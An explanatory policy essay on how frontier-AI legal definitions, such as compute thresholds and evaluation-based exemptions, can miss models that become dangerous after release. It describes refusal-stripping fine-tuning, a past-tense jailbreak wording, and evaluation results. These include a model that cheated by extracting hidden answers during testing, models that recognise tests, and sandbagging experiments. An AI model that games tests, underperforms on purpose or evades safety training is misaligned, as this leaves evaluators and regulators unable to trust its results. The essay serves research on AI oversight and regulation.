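# How frontier AI definitions can miss foundation models that become dangerous after release

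## What is a frontier definition, and what does it mean for one to miss a model?

A frontier definition is the legal test that decides which AI models fall under rules for the most capable or most hazardous AI. If a model meets the test, its developer takes on duties that most developers don't have, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. If it doesn't, few or none of those duties apply. But models change after release, as people train them further, connect them to tools and combine them with other models. These changes can make a model capable of serious harm even if it fell outside the definition, or if its developer tested it and judged it safe.

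### From training to release

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers start with pre-training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a cheaper stage that follows, developers shape the raw model into something useful. Much of that work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning can continue after release, and people other than the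 original developer can do it.

Training compute, the usual measure of how much computing went into a model, is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its training required. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would keep about 53,000 of these chips busy for a week at full rated speed. They estimate that the computing for such a run would cost roughly $7 million, and $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

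Before releasing a model, a careful developer carries out an initial evaluation to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon, and to test how strong the model's safeguards are. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a capable model for harm. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, and add others around it, such as filters that block harmful questions or answers.

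A model's safeguards are separate from its capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products, launched that September, as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable is for general use, while Mythos goes only to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. A model can thus pass an initial evaluation because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because it has the ability and reliably refuses to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers have recently released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, so much of the safety of those models depends on the safeguards staying in place.

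Whether a model's safeguards stay in place depends partly on how it is released. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and people use the model through a website or programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and no one can recall the copies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) associates open models with benefits to innovation, competition, privacy and science, and with easier misuse by malicious actors. Openness also helps outsiders inspect a model, including for safety research, so a regulator who treats open release only as a hazard would lose some of these benefits.

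### Why the rules cover only a few models

Most AI systems could not cause a catastrophe, and many are made by small firms or university groups that could not afford to test extensively for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers who worry about large-scale harm therefore want a test that picks out a short list of models. Compute thresholds produce such a list. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and only two with more than 10^26. The list will grow if the trends of that time continue, and the paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

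"Frontier" can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, or any model above a certain level of risk, as Toner and Fist point out in their write-up of a series of expert workshops on the subject. Under the first definition, a model can stop counting as frontier only because better ones have appeared, even though it is as dangerous as before. The second definition still covers that model, and over time it comes to include many models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist thought the first definition was the more feasible basis for regulation, because uncertainty is greatest at the cutting edge and governments most need visibility there. But that definition can miss a model that becomes dangerous some time after release, because by then the model may be far behind the cutting edge.

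Whichever meaning lawmakers have in mind, they need something to measure. They can measure what goes into a model, which a developer knows before training begins, or what the finished model can do and how much risk it poses.

Training compute is the leading measure of inputs. A developer can estimate it in advance and calculate it cheaply, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the model's design. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold tends to spare small developers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". They are imprecise because inferring risk from compute takes several steps. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to mean lower loss (fewer errors on the training task), which tends to mean greater capability, which tends to mean greater risk. Each of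 these correlations is imperfect, and the weaknesses compound. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

Pre-training loss has since become a weaker guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The index draws on tests with differing set-ups, so small gaps deserve little weight, but the upward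 trend is clear. The same article cites Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns regulators that a threshold of 10^26 used alone may miss capable models. He says that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, though the change would probably affect it more than most of its rivals.

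Testing the finished model comes closer to measuring what the law is concerned with, but it is harder. Results are available only once the model exists, experts disagree about which tests to use, and a model may later prove more capable than its tests showed. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve a closer look, then capability tests to decide what precautions each one needs. This is sensible, but it means nobody is obliged to run capability tests on a model that the filter doesn't select.

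### Too little and too much

Lawyers call a legal definition underinclusive if it leaves out cases it should cover given the law's purpose, and overinclusive if it covers cases that the purpose gives no reason to cover. The definition in a law against catastrophic misuse is not underinclusive just because it leaves out a biased hiring tool, even if that tool may need regulating under another law.

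Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, collected these ideas into a list of requirements for legal definitions and traced each to legal principles recognised in the European Union and the United States or to good legislative practice. Overinclusion violates proportionality, the principle that public action should not go further than its aim requires. Underinclusion makes a rule ineffective, and it happens easily. In one of Schuett's examples, some definitions describe AI as a system that achieves goals. They would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators ought to worry about such a car.

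A good definition must also be precise, so that it is clear whether a given case falls under it; understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge; practicable, so that applying it takes little effort and only information people typically have; and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

It is hard for a frontier definition to be precise, practicable and flexible at once. A fixed FLOP threshold is about as precise and practicable as a legal test can be, but it is not very flexible, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. A test based on whether a model "poses a severe risk" would stay relevant as algorithms improve, but developers could not be sure which models it covered. Changing the FLOP threshold does not resolve the conflict either. Heim and Koessler observe that a low threshold may cover too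 many models and a high one too few, and that nobody knows with any confidence how much risk goes with a given amount of compute.

A definition can be underinclusive from the start if it leaves out a model that already has a dangerous ability. It can also become underinclusive later, without any change to the law, if someone modifies a model that it correctly left out at release and the model becomes dangerous.

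### The 2023 origin of the concern

Much of the present debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that "could" turn out dangerous enough to threaten the public with severe harm, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, or by evading human control through deception. They deliberately chose "could" over "do" because many of the precautions they proposed, such as risk assessment before release, have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do.

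Under a footnote to the 2023 definition, a foundation model counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune and adapt it to pose a severe risk in some narrow domain. Read literally, the definition therefore already includes models that become dangerous after release. But it gives no way to tell which models those are, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it was not precise enough for regulatory use. They described three problems that make these models hard to identify.

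The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills sometimes seem to improve suddenly. Some researchers think these jumps come from the way the tests score answers; Anderljung and colleagues reply that the outcomes that matter in practice are often all-or-nothing, such as whether a car crashes. Whoever is right, nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform, and changes after release can add abilities that earlier tests could not have found. The paper's examples are fine-tuning, access to tools such as search engines, and better prompting. Telling a language model to reason step by step, for instance, improved its problem-solving, and users discovered techniques of this kind on models that had already been released.

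The deployment safety problem is that safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Developers also cannot simply remove every harmful ability, because the same ability often serves good and bad ends. A model that can draft a company's newsletter can also draft propaganda, and whether a use is harmful depends on context that is not available during training.

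The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread through open release, theft and imitation. Training a leading model is very expensive but running one is cheap, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, a Stanford group fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600.

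The problems are worse in combination. If a developer releases a model without knowing of a dangerous ability, proliferation can give criminals that ability before anyone has discovered it, and later improvements to the safeguards will not apply to the copies. Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 were yet this dangerous, and presented their proposals as preparation for the next generation.

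As one of several options for a workable test, they suggested a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which was more than any known model had used at the time. One weakness, which they note in an appendix, is that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and release it openly, and someone else could then train it further until the total compute passed the threshold.

### Model M

To illustrate that weakness, suppose Company A trains Model M, a general-purpose language model, with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, this would take ten thousand A100 chips about 42 weeks and cost around $56 million in computing. Model M passes its initial evaluation because the evaluators find no capability they judge dangerous and the model refuses the harmful requests they try. Company A then publishes the weights for anyone to download.

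Company B downloads M and fine-tunes it with a further 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Company C then fine-tunes B's version with another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Step | FLOP added | Total FLOP in the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A trains Model M | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Company B fine-tunes M | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Company C fine-tunes B's version | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

B and C use a lot of compute for companies modifying an existing model. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. B's share is close to 19%. Most real modifiers would add very little to the running total, however much they changed the model's behaviour. The invented figures are large so that the method of counting makes a difference. No company in the chain has itself used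 10^26 FLOP, but C's final model took more than that to make. Counting only C's own work gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh of the total.

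## How can a definition based on evaluation results miss a dangerous model?

A regulator could rely on test results instead of counting FLOP. Because Model M passed its initial evaluation, the regulator might exempt M and every weaker model, and concentrate on more capable models. Anderljung and colleagues considered such a definition in an appendix to their 2023 white paper.

### The known-safe reference

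Under this definition, the rules apply only to models that exceed the most capable broad models that testers have shown to lack sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues listed this as an option but did not recommend it. They saw two advantages. The threshold would move quickly as results from newer models came in, and the set of regulated models would narrow as regulators learned which models were dangerous.

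With R for the reference model and N for a new one, the reasoning runs:

1. Tests have shown that R lacks dangerous capabilities.
2. N will perform worse than R.
3. A model that performs worse than R also lacks any dangerous capability that R lacks.
4. Neither model will gain a dangerous capability after release.
5. So the rules can safely leave out both models.

The appendix does not state premise 4, but without it the conclusion holds only on the day of the test.

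The objections in the appendix mostly concern premise 2. A developer needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, so the regulator has to predict N's performance from a plan. N may have a better algorithm or dataset than R even if it uses less compute and data. Anderljung and colleagues argue that N may be risky merely because it differs from R, unless the regulator can tell trivial differences from important ones. The information needed to tell them apart is often sensitive and hard to interpret. For example, pre-training loss would not have predicted the gains between the three versions of Claude Sonnet.

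Premise 3 would be true if capability were a single quantity, like height. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that the same system excels on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks. Suppose R scores 80 on coding, 80 on law and 30 on troubleshooting virology experiments, while N scores 60, 60 and 50. N has the lower average, 57 against 63. If danger begins at a virology score of 40, the rule exempts N, the more dangerous model. The regulator could require N to be worse than R on every dangerous skill, but would then have to test N on all of those skills, which the rule was meant to avoid.

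An error in premise 1 does more damage under this rule than under most rules, because a mistaken pass for R also exempts every model that ranks below R. The rule also uses the most capable model that has passed as its reference, and other things equal, that model's pass is the most likely to be a mistake.

Premise 4 can fail if Company B fine-tunes Model M, the reference model, on specialist laboratory data. B's version may score slightly lower than M on general tests because the extra training concentrated on one subject. The rule would then exempt it as a weaker version of a safe model, regardless of what it had learned about laboratory work.

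### A pass holds for the conditions tested

An evaluation produces a finding about one model in one set-up. For Model M, the set-up and the later changes might look like this.

| Condition | During M's initial evaluation | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version Company A finished | B and C train it further |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals and filters in place | Someone runs M without the filters and trains away the refusals |
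| Tools | A chat window and a calculator | Someone connects a search engine, laboratory software or another model |
| Elicitation effort | A few weeks of prompting on a fixed budget | Thousands of people try new methods for years |
| Users | The evaluators and some recruited novices | People with specialist training or far more money |
| Outside defences | DNA suppliers screen their orders | A supplier stops screening |

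Elicitation, in the fourth row, is how evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and software that has a model revise its own work or has several copies criticise one another. Outsiders can use all of these after release. Anderljung and colleagues add automated searches for better prompts, and point out that a model with tools can improve when the tools do, even if nobody changes the model. They also expected companies to start building tools for AI, whereas most tools in 2023 were designed for people.

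In red-teaming, evaluators act as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what the team finds. In one case, rewording harmful requests in the past tense got around a model's safety training. A team that didn't try this would have recorded a refusal.

Defences outside the model are easy to forget. Anderljung and colleagues expected some models to drop out of the frontier category as society's defences improved. By the same reasoning, an unchanged model can become more dangerous after it passes an evaluation if a defence fails.

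### Why a pass turns out to be wrong

When a model that passed its evaluation later enables harm, there are three quite different explanations, and the remedy depends on which is correct.

The test may have missed a capability that the model already had. Perhaps Model M could find serious software flaws if it had a day to work on each program, but the evaluators gave it ten minutes. In that case, Model M should not have passed, and better testing would have prevented the mistake.

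The evaluators may also have known about the capability and relied on safeguards to contain it. Suppose instead that Company A had found that M could give useful help with a biological weapon and had trained it to refuse. The test results would be accurate, but the company would be making a mistake if it published the weights on the assumption that the refusals would stay in place. More capability testing would not have helped, because the evaluators already knew what M could do.

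In the remaining case, the capability did not exist at release. Company C trains B's version of M on data that M was not trained on, or connects it to tools that did not exist when M was released. Company A's evaluators could have done excellent work and still passed M. Finding the danger would have required evaluating the later model or forecasting what it could do.

These explanations are harder to tell apart in practice. For example, it is unclear whether the users who discovered step-by-step prompting uncovered an ability or added one. One workable way to assign responsibility is to ask whether the evaluators could have brought out the ability with the methods and money available to them at the time. Refusals add to the difficulty, because evaluators who tested only the version of M that refuses harmful requests cannot tell whether M lacks the ability to help or has it and refuses.

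A definition based on evaluation results treats all three cases alike. It records a pass, and the model stays outside the rules.

### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose evaluators ask Model M to carry out a dangerous task 100 times, for instance to write working code that exploits a flaw in some program, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

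(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

A true success rate of about 3% is compatible with a test that records no successes. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a success. The true rate may also be much lower, or zero.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
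| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 3% of attempts succeed, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and should expect about 30 successes in 1,000. Nobody can limit the number of attempts on a downloaded model. Even 30,000 straight failures would not rule out a success rate of about ten in 100,000 uses.

How much this matters depends on how easily the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker can quickly check whether code breaks into a test machine, so one good answer among 30 bad ones is useful. Checking a laboratory protocol takes materials, skill and weeks of work, so a 3% success rate is much less useful there.

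The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the attempts are seldom independent. If the 100 attempts are ten tries at each of ten tasks, and all the tries at a given task have the same result, the evaluators have only ten independent observations, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. All 100 attempts may also fail because of the same clumsy prompt or missing tool, which an attacker could fix.

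The test questions may also not resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes models whose behaviour depends on some feature of the input that is rare in testing and common after release. One of its everyday examples is a self-driving car whose safety tests included too little snow. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature appears in 0.1% of test questions and 5% of real ones. A test of 100 questions has less than a 10% chance of containing it, while 10,000 real questions will contain it about 500 times. Evaluators need different questions, because repeating the same test doesn't help much.

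### How far elicitation moves scores

The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have. For Model M, that would be like raising training compute from 8 × 10^25 FLOP to between 4 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, without any further training.

More recent work by the institute shows that the gain depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Their main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI and five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain compared with the largest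 token budget that published evaluations usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
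| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages hide wide differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains on software engineering are small because published tests already use budgets large enough to reveal nearly all the capability this method can bring out.

The cybersecurity results bear most directly on dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues reused data from 71 tasks in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. All ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. For those models, the score at the limit is only a lower bound, and the data do not show how much higher they could score with more tokens.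 Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can underestimate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

Allowing repeated answers raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. But the scoring counted the best answer a model gave, which a real user would have to identify. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they weren't. An attacker whose code either works or fails gets this kind of feedback by running it.

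The format of a test can affect a model's score as much as the effort put into testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a test of bias can score 99% on the same questions once the answer options are removed. If a legal threshold were set at 95%, that model would fall below it with the answer options and above it without them.

Outside evaluators have had trouble finding an upper limit to what some models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures,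 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

That same month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities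 were "getting harder to measure". An exemption for models below some level of capability requires an upper bound, and these evaluators could not get one from testing alone.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better, or performs worse, when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to what it will do after release.

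Models' ability to recognise tests is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The wording of the question shifted scores by up to 0.08, so small differences between models mean little. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

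Models find realistic tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the AI Security Institute compared records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with runs of ordinary tasks in its test software. Models did hardly better than chance at telling them apart. But when prompted, they could distinguish real use from the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research. This is discouraging for anyone testing for rare and dangerous behaviour, because the dangerous situation itself may reveal that it is a test.

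The evidence is much less settled on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes experiments that adjusted this awareness directly, with effects that differed between models in size and direction.

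A model's written comments about being tested are also an unreliable sign of whether it has recognised a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that researchers found internal signs of test recognition in Claude models on about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw GPT-5.6 Sol mention being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

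Developers publish some evidence of how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) examined the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity linked test recognition to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found almost nothing in the card on whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the test.

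Most of these studies examine how a model tends to behave, but a frontier definition usually concerns what a model can do. A more relevant finding for a definition is sandbagging, which means scoring below one's real ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Under a definition based on evaluation results, high scores would in fact lead to restrictions, which would also give the developer a reason to test the model less thoroughly. Without cheating, the developer could stop trying new prompts once the model had scored low enough to avoid restrictions. The evidence that modest test budgets understate capability is currently much stronger than the evidence that models hide it.

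### Adding a safety margin

Evaluators know that their tests can understate a model's capabilities, and they can allow for this by passing only models that fall short of the danger line by a wide margin. If Model M fails both the dangerous task and much easier versions of it, the result is more reassuring than a near miss. Such a margin works well for moderate, predictable improvements, provided that evaluators know how wide to make it.

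To do that, they need to estimate what other people will add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one developer's policy at 75% on whether its elicitation matched the efforts of likely attackers. In the policy, the developer promised to extrapolate to the resources that such attackers have. The reviewers wanted to know what resources the developer assumed and how much compute it would spend on fine-tuning. Attackers' resources differ greatly, and a margin suited to a lone amateur would be far too small for a government.

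Evaluators also need tests with tasks too hard for the model to solve. A margin is the distance between a model's score and the danger line. They cannot measure it if the model solves their hardest tasks, or if the estimate of its score is as wide as GPT-5.6 Sol's, which ranges from 13 to 11,400 hours. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, which would at least show whether a model was still improving when the test ended.

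A margin on capability protects against the loss of safeguards only if the evaluators test the model with its safeguards off, or go further and fine-tune it for the harmful task themselves. A wide margin can also cover many models unnecessarily. A tenfold margin in training compute, for example, would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 10^25. On the estimates for April 2025, that would have raised the number of publicly available models covered from two to about 30, and most of the added models might never have become dangerous.

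Finally, the evaluators have to decide how long a period the margin should cover. For a hosted model, they can choose six months and then test again with whatever methods people have invented by then. Company A cannot do the same for Model M, because people will still be using the downloaded copies after six months. Its margin would have to cover every improvement anyone might make to M for as long as people keep the weights.

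## How does fine-tuning change what a released model can do?

Fine-tuning can make a released model more dangerous by removing its refusals of harmful requests it could already fulfill, or by adding an ability it lacked. Removing refusals is cheap, and researchers have done it many times. Adding a dangerous ability takes more money, data and skill, and published attempts have had mixed results.

### What happens during fine-tuning

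A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies examples of the text they want. The training software checks how much probability the model gave to each token in the examples, then changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. Each change uses a small batch of examples and is called a step. Researchers often count steps as a rough measure of an attacker's effort. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the software changes the weights to make the rewarded ones more likely.

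Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one part of a model is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million numbers. LoRA keeps those weights fixed during training and trains two smaller tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, whose product is added to the original. The two smaller tables contain 64,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as in the full table.

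A little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal because the model already has most of what it needs for the new behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which argues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If so, training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, and a little more training can make that knowledge accessible again.

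### Removing refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it to. The models they tested are now outdated, but later work has confirmed the finding.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on a benchmark run by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, gives some idea of what it costs to remove a model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for a few dollars, removed it from a commercial model hosted by its developer. For less than $200, LoRA fine-tuning on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of computing costs, $200 buys about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 0.001% of Model M's running compute total.

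In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, searching for the most damaging version of each attack. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging attack, including five that other researchers had given special defences. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

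Fine-tuning on harmless data also did some damage. One version of Meta's Llama 3 had an average score of 0.35 afterward, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. So Company B could weaken M's refusals while trying only to build a better customer-service assistant.

Larger models have fared no better so far. In preliminary tests with fewer attacks, Hossain and colleagues got scores of 0.88 from a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 from one with 70 billion. *Guardrails Under Test* mentions a successful removal on Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It also says nobody has publicly established whether the newest and largest open models resist the same treatment. My guess is that they don't, since nothing in the results suggests that size helps.

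A high score on these tests means that a model's answers are detailed and convincing, but they may be wrong. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much general ability a model could lose, one eight-billion-parameter model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. The model looked harmful but had lost most of the competence that would make it useful to a criminal.

Removing refusals also matters less if a model already seldom refuses. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, 27 models fully refused only 57% of nearly 2,500 terrorism-related prompts. Presenting the same request as research rather than as a plan to cause harm raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two models in the sample, whose safety training had already been removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

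### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers removed the refusals from the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI's safety policy also tracks AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little more training would not change this.

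OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget (at least $1 million), but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker would be a serious threat, though others could be more capable. Company B's fine-tuning of Model M would cost about $10.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, slightly more than a seven-figure budget would cover.

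The team began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges, where it could use a command line and a browser.

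The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both domains. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results of OpenAI's own biology tests.

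| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher, even before the extra training |

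On the long-form questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the expert score of 54% on published protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

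Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and being able to use the browser. Therefore, even in the most determined attempt to add a dangerous ability, most of the improvement came from uncovering an ability the model already had or from letting it look things up.

The training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints on five simulated networks that required carrying out an attack from start to finish. Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

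The original model never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Most failures happened because it managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. It had already been trained extensively in these general skills, and more practice at hacking challenges did not fix the problems.

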